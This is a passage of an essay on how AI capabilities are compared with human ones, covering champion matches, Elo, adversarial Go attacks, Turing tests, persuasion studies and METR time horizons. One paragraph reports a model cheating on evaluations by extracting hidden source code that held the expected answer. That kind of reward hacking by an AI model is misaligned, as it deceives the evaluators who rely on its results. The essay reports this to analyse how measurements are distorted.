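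Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. The test includes tasks such as recalling the name of someone from yesterday's conversation, or formatting a document to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Developers can work around this weakness by putting a long record of past work into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail once days or weeks of material have accumulated. That is a reasonable ground for not giving full marks, though an employer may care only that an assistant remembers a deadline.

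The objection about human constructs applies here too, because the ten abilities come from patterns in people's scores, and there may be a better way to divide up what machines can do. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly check whether a system can do a list of tasks that educated people can do, whether or not it does them in a human way. They also admit that other weights would be reasonable, that the examples are specific to English, and that the total can hide a severe weakness, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

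The "well-educated adult" is also a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, can't keep a rhythm or would struggle with a question about the Guardian Council of Iran. A typical graduate would therefore score below 100%, but the summary of results includes no human score, so it doesn't show how far below.

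The scale's upper limit is too low to test whether a machine is smarter than every human. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, which is the most that even the best mathematician alive could score.

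## Contests between machines and individual people

A contest can show which side is better even when both would get full marks on a test. The opponent is also a known person, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the median adult is defined or whether a sample included the right people. But the result covers only one task and one or a few people.

### Matches against champions

| Year | Machine | Opponent | Format | Result |
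|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | Six games of chess | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, quiz champions | Two games of *Jeopardy!*, winnings added up | Watson $77,147, Jennings $24,000, Rutter $21,600 |
| 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players | Five games of Go | AlphaGo won 4–1 |

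Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in only 19 moves. He complained that IBM's team could study his whole career while he had seen none of the new machine's games. The rules also let the team change the program between games. After the second game Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine and asked for its logs. IBM denied this and later published the logs, but declined another match and retired Deep Blue.

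Deep Blue's win showed that a machine could beat the world champion in a match, but not yet that the best machines usually would. The score is weak evidence about which side was stronger, because only three games had a winner, and two equally good players would each have a 50% chance of winning at least two out of three. Analysts found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could probably have drawn, which would have made the match 3–3. Five years later the next world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with another program, Deep Fritz, after practising against a copy of it for months.

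The complaints about Watson concerned the buzzer. On *Jeopardy!*, the first contestant to buzz after the host finishes reading a clue may answer. Watson received the clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, so it could press faster than human reflexes allow. Jennings and Rutter could compete only by guessing when the host would stop, and pressing too early briefly locked them out. They also had to compete with each other for every clue, which lowered both their totals. Watson's knowledge was clearly extensive, although it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Its winning margin reflects both that knowledge and its speed.

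Before his match, Lee Sedol had seen only the games AlphaGo played five months earlier against a much weaker professional, and the program had improved a great deal since. AlphaGo's 4–1 win is also less conclusive than it looks, since a player exactly as good as the opponent has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Later results removed the doubt. Around New Year 2017, a new version won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and that May it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Lee retired in 2019 and called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

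### Elo ratings

Chess players have a more precise way to describe such gaps. The Elo system gives each player a rating and uses the difference between two ratings to predict the result. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points behind expects 0.24, one who is 400 behind expects 0.09, and one who is 800 behind expects 1/101, or about 0.01. That could mean one win in a hundred games or two draws.

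After each game, both players' ratings change to reflect the result. A common rule for strong players adds 10 times the actual score minus the expected score. If the player who is 800 points behind draws, their rating rises by 10 × (0.5 − 0.01), or 4.9 points. If they lose, it falls by only 0.1.

The formula also shows that some "superhuman" results are modest. Rybka was rated 2902 in 2006, which AI Impacts took as the end of the human range in chess. That was only 51 points above Kasparov's peak rating of 2851, from 1999, so Kasparov at his peak could have expected to score about 4.3 points in ten games against Rybka.

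Rating lists now put the best engines at around 3600 and the best people a little above 2800, which is the 800-point gap in the example. Engines are certainly much stronger, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how much. Engines mostly play other engines and people mostly play other people, so their ratings come from largely separate pools. Because the formula uses only rating differences, adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave all the predictions for games between engines unchanged, but it would lower a human champion's expected score against the top engine from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 560. Only games between people and engines can establish the distance between the pools, and the best players now rarely play top engines on equal terms.

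### A way to beat superhuman Go programs

Elo also assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones even more easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary started by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

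A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo first learned to trick it into passing too early, which ends the game. When researchers blocked this trick, the program learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

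The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was running at a setting far stronger than any human player. When KataGo searched much further ahead, taking over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs. Its results against KataGo would put its Elo rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while its results against amateurs would put it below theirs, so no single rating can describe both.

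People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other top programs this way.

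KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. A new adversary, after more training, won 47% of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another adversary that won 56% of games against KataGo after KataGo had received further defensive training.

KataGo beats professionals in ordinary play, so it would be odd to conclude that Pelrine is better at Go. But the people AlphaGo beat had no chance to search for a weakness of this kind. A machine's win shows that it was better under those rules and against that style of play, and a different opponent may find a style that beats it. People have blind spots too, but someone who lost a ring of stones this way would probably be more careful in the next game, whereas a program whose training has finished repeats the mistake.

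### The Turing test

The test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 is also a contest between a machine and a person. In its three-party form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must decide which is human. People often say a machine passes if interrogators have no more than a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, these figures come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman.

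In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

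The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. Random guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
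| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 other online workers. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over its human rivals was barely statistically significant, but interrogators again failed to pick out the person.

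One objection is that the models passed only with the persona, which people wrote for them. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is fair, but needing a persona is still a weakness. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

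Interrogators identified the human correctly in most games against ELIZA, so they weren't simply guessing. This is evidence against another objection, that people are easy to fool. ELIZA's 23% seems to support that objection, but many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

A more serious problem is that the test may have little to do with intelligence. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) traces back to the 1980s the criticism that success may reflect human culture and style instead of general ability. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they picked a witness as the human because it did not know something, they were unusually likely to be right. A machine that shows too much knowledge reveals that it is a machine, so a more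 intelligent machine may have to hide more to pass.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that most common criticisms of the test are unfair to Turing and apply instead to a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. That may well be right historically, but it doesn't change what the interrogators in these games asked about.

The results extend beyond American English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would do better than American ones, because models learn from much less Finnish text, but a language model passed the test in Finland too.

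GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, but that doesn't prove it seems more human than 73% of people. It might have a 73% chance against everyone, or beat some people nearly always and others rarely. Each person was a witness in only four games, spread over several machines, so we can't tell from the data which is true. Jones and Bergen come close to treating a win rate as a share of people when they write that a successful machine must appear more human than half of the people it faces. A 50% win rate could also come from interrogators who can't tell the difference and guess in every game.

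### Persuading people

Contests over persuasion come closer to measuring how a machine compares with particular people, because each human persuader takes part many times. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rate their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

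| Persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top 10% or so of online workers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. The improvement could be due to chance.

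The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so part of the AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims, whether or not they were accurate.

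Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each individual's effect. The best person, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each debater had only about 18 conversations before coaching, so the statistical method pulls individual estimates strongly towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16. The data therefore provide no evidence that any individual beats the AI, though they can't rule out a rare exception.

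The debaters were also working outside their usual setting, since competitive debating is spoken and speakers try to convince trained judges, not a stranger in a chat window. The canvassers' task in a further experiment was closer to their usual job. They asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and they came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years, though they too had to work by text. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

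These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

### Olympiads and tournaments

A tournament can test a machine against many people at once on problems new to all of them. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its own. Official grading is better evidence because the company doesn't choose the graders. Five human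 contestants, all still at school or just out of it, beat both systems with full marks.

The machines did better two months later at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for universities. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google DeepMind's solved 10, while the best human team solved 11. Each human team has three students sharing one computer, so OpenAI's system outscored every group of three as well as every individual there.

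Forecasting tournaments test a broader kind of judgement. Entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup estimate the probability of events such as a US state restricting the building of data centres. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

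A high rank in such a tournament depends partly on who makes a serious effort. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among those the bot was below the middle. An AI that comes first has also beaten the serious entrants, but luck helps whoever comes first out of hundreds, and developers entered several different AIs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

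Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between bots and professional forecasters. Its round in early 2026 had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the team of professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. An analysis from July 2026, using another set of questions, found that AI matched the best human forecasters. AI and the best human forecasters were probably close by the summer of 2026, with the humans perhaps slightly ahead when they worked as a team.

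### Blind comparisons of professional work

Most jobs have no championship, but OpenAI built a benchmark for them that compares a machine's work with one professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. An expert from the same occupation compares the two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

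When the benchmark came out in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These two results are the company's own figures for its own products on its own benchmark, although the blind grading makes them more credible than most such claims.

Counting ties as successes makes the machine look somewhat better. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50% scores 50%, which suggests equality even though the experts preferred the person much more often than the model. This matters less when the score is 83%, because the experts preferred the person in only 17% of comparisons.

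The model also faces different opponents in each occupation, so a model that does well across all 44 has matched a composite of professionals. It hasn't necessarily matched the best nurse or the best lawyer, because it competes against only one experienced professional on each task. A good document doesn't show that the model could do the rest of the job, such as finding out from a confused client what the document should be about.

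## Time, tools, attempts and cost: making the conditions comparable

A blind comparison of two documents leaves out how each side produced its document. A lawyer may have spent a day on a memo that a model wrote in minutes, and the model may have had tools that the lawyer lacked. A reader can't judge from the result which of them is more able without knowing how much of it was due to these conditions.

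### Performance and competence

Psychologists face the same problem with babies. A baby who drops a favourite toy may know that it will fall but have poor control of their hands. Babies stare for longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that machines, too, may fail a test because of its conditions and not because they lack the ability. It calls the knowledge or ability a system has its competence, and what the system does when tested its performance.

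Fixed lists of answers can put machines at a disadvantage. Some image-recognition programs confidently label certain patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person might describe one such pattern as black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, but the program has to pick a label from its list. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, and the people's choices matched the program's more often than chance would explain. The match was only partial, so the list probably explains only part of the difference.

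Video game matches against programs often put people at a disadvantage. Firestone notes that programs that beat the best players may see the whole map all the time and react faster than any human could, much as Watson could press its buzzer faster than its human opponents. A win under those conditions is weak evidence of better strategy.

Preparation also affects performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

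Anyone who dislikes a result can blame the conditions, so the distinction is useful only if researchers then change the suspected condition and test again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks were given tests with only two possible answers. They learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. Firestone concludes that those networks really did differ from people in this respect.

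Human scores need as much scrutiny as machine scores. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine human scores much less sceptically, and so compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

### How the time allowed can reverse a result

AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, but they fail at many tasks that a person would eventually finish. A short time limit therefore favours the agent, and a long one favours the person.

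METR's results for GPT-5 illustrate how a time limit can change the comparison. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an overall success rate of roughly half. With a one-hour limit, the agent would still complete nearly half of these tasks, while a typical expert would complete none. If the limit were four hours, a typical expert would finish them all, but the agent might still complete only about half.

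Machines can also need more time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal step before answering, as many times as the tester allows. One question was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model's leading answer for what was too big was "jars". After more, it was "glow sticks", which is correct. A tester who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't understand the sentence.

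The time limit can decide the winner, so a result at a single limit is weak evidence of who is more able. Testing both sides at several limits is more informative. Another approach is to use time to measure how hard a task is.

### METR's time horizon

METR does this with its time horizon. Its tasks come from several collections, including RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from 2024. METR pays skilled people to complete each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates or its testers' times.

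Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where

- $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$;
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is exactly one half when $t = h$;
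- $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the curve from item response theory without the guessing, and with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the method, estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 later reached about two hours and 17 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

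The horizon is much shorter if one wants an agent to succeed more often. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads about four hours for Mythos Preview off METR's 80% chart. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four, then $\beta$ is 1, and the curve gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
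| Agent's chance of success | 99% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 29% |

The first and last columns are the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same set of tasks. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a model still succeeds about half the time on the longest tasks, its 50% horizon depends on very few of them or is longer than all of them.

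Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. Suppose an agent honestly solves four out of ten long tasks, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those runs are discarded. The 50% horizon would be shorter than these tasks by the first method and longer by the other two.

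METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer evidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the work-week figure rests partly on judgements that nobody has checked by having people do the tasks.

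### Why sixteen hours isn't two days of a person's work

An agent's 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work, and the agent may finish much sooner. It doesn't mean the agent is as able as a person with 16 hours to spend, because the agent fails half the time on tasks that take people that long, and the measurement excludes people's failures.

The people METR times are also newcomers to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who may need two hours for something a person familiar with the project does much faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. In follow-up work, METR found that agents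 did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that these differences matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A curve through the two October results crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far short of a work week. The success rate also depended on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

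Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for vague or impossible tasks. Estimates that infer the horizon from models' general capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office. But his comparison exaggerates the gap in ability, because the human times aren't comparable. He mentions an estimate that an expert in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people behind METR's times. Employees also choose which tasks to give their agents, and may give them harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

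Other tests of real work support this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design tests of AI that it could use in its research. According to Faisal, METR's staff considered none of the results good enough to use, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, whereas every model a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

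### Models, harnesses and whole systems

A change of harness can make as much difference as a new model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores that GPT-6 Astra received on 3 September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that applies Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The same model scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers couldn't use and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

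The benchmark compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people needed. Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average, presumably with the harness that gave the higher score. Counting actions removes the advantage of fast reflexes, but it doesn't limit how much either side thinks between actions, so a player who works through hundreds of possibilities before each move can look as efficient as one who sees the answer at once.

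The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other models, because they can all use the Standard harness. The choice is less obvious for a comparison with people. People have their own ways of remembering what they have tried, so a harness that manages a model's memory may only make up for something the model lacks. But OpenAI's engineers did part of the work of managing memory for Astra, and nobody did this for the human players.

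Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how the parts of a system work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model tested alone may behave differently from the product people use. Human brains also have specialised parts, and we don't test each part separately to judge whether a person is intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues raise the objection that, under their own proposal, the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness. This is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want, at a minimum, the human participants to have the same tools.

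Giving both sides the same tool makes the rules equal, but the tool may help one side much more. A programming environment is of little use to someone who can't program. Whether to allow a tool depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles that involve continuing a pattern by analogy. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Allowing that tool would be fair in a test of analogy but would invalidate a test of counting.

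Safety filters can also lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do. In GDPx, a set of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, each model worked in its own harness where possible and had up to eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Astra came first when the three fields in which filters interfered were excluded. A customer who needs help in those fields has reason to prefer the original ranking, since a model that refuses a task is no more useful to them than one that can't do it.

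### Speed, copies and cost

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually create the other two.

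One can partly separate these advantages by asking what people would need to catch up. If more time would be enough, the machine's advantage is speed. If they would need more people, the advantage is collective, and if neither would help, it is quality. The AI that out-persuaded coached debaters lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its responses to roughly human length and speed, so most of that lead seems to have come from responding faster and at greater length.

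Running more copies helps most when it is easy to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 16 independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the two-hour tasks, and more attempts would have helped little with those. Ten agents that each succeed half the time would solve 99.9% of tasks if their failures were independent, but only about two thirds if their failures overlapped as much as GPT-5's did. A thousand copies of the machine in the table with Ana, Ben and Cy would all be bad at navigation, whereas three different people can make up for one another's weaknesses.

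Many short tasks also don't make one long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split them up. Debugging a complicated system is harder to split up, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

A thousand fast copies of a model that divide up a problem, exchange results and return one answer can reasonably be treated as one competitor, but the natural comparison is then with a group of people. A supermarket chain can do many things that Einstein couldn't, and nobody concludes that it is smarter than he was. Some scholars would reject the comparison with a single person for a different reason. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes their view that language models are less like individual minds than like libraries or markets,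 which give people access to what others have worked out. That view fits a chatbot that summarises a book better than it fits agents that work on a problem together.

Altman's 10,000 agents would have worked a total of 960,000 hours in four days. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 480 years, or about 12 careers, to work that long. If the agents did solve a Millennium Prize problem, we learn a lot about what OpenAI can do with its computers, but much less about whether one agent is a better mathematician than one person.

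Smaller groups of agents are already normal at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news report on the company's figures, says that by mid-October more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. OpenAI reports that, at list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The larger sum would pay 23 people $1,000 each for the day. OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This directly compares agents with colleagues, although nobody had to act on the answer.

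Cost comparisons, like score comparisons, depend on the test conditions. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra did not, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. Fable might have been much cheaper at a lower setting without scoring much worse.

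A success can also cost far more than an attempt. In GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and succeeded at 12%, or about $430 per completed task. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16.29 per task and succeeded at 10.9%, or about $150 per completed task. A professional might charge more than either for a job of several hours, but an employer who uses the models also has to pay someone to check which work is correct.

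## The dispute over whether present systems have reached human level

People can accept all the test results so far and still disagree about whether machines have reached human level, because they may disagree about what the results are evidence of. Such a dispute arose in February 2026, when two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen et al.) argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence.

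### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. This requires breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. They set no exact threshold, but people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it calculates better than any person.

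Chen and colleagues argue mainly that we should judge machines the way we judge one another. We talk to a new colleague and watch how she solves problems, and evidence that she understands her job builds up without our looking inside her head. Johnson, in an article for UC San Diego, describes three tiers of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence required | Reached, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
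| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Some who argue that present systems have reached human level don't think general intelligence requires the superhuman tier, because very few people reach it either. They also point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. This is true, since hardly anyone could show PhD-level ability in several fields.

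### The objections they answer

Chen and colleagues reply to several objections, some more convincingly than others. They answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew two good responses to this. Daniel Story found it odd to call the demand for a body anthropocentric when the definition itself refers to what humans can do. Will Conner noted that Hawking did have a body. His case shows that someone can lose most movement and stay brilliant, but not that intelligence can develop without any physical experience.

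Another objection is that models need far more data than children do to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took a single year. They assume that intelligence means performance. By Chollet's definition, however, the master who took one year is more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge and practised equally hard each year.

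A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) makes a related complaint, accusing Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard when it suits them. The commenter objects that they excuse a model from matching the best number theorists because no individual masters every field, even though no individual has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. The commenter compares this to firing a projectile from a cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. Whether this objection matters again depends on the definition, because an answer can be correct even if producing it took extra resources.

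Models also "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge is weak, and that one could check her warnings against her mistakes. This is a better objection than simply pointing out that models make errors, because it concerns an ability that people have and that researchers could test in models.

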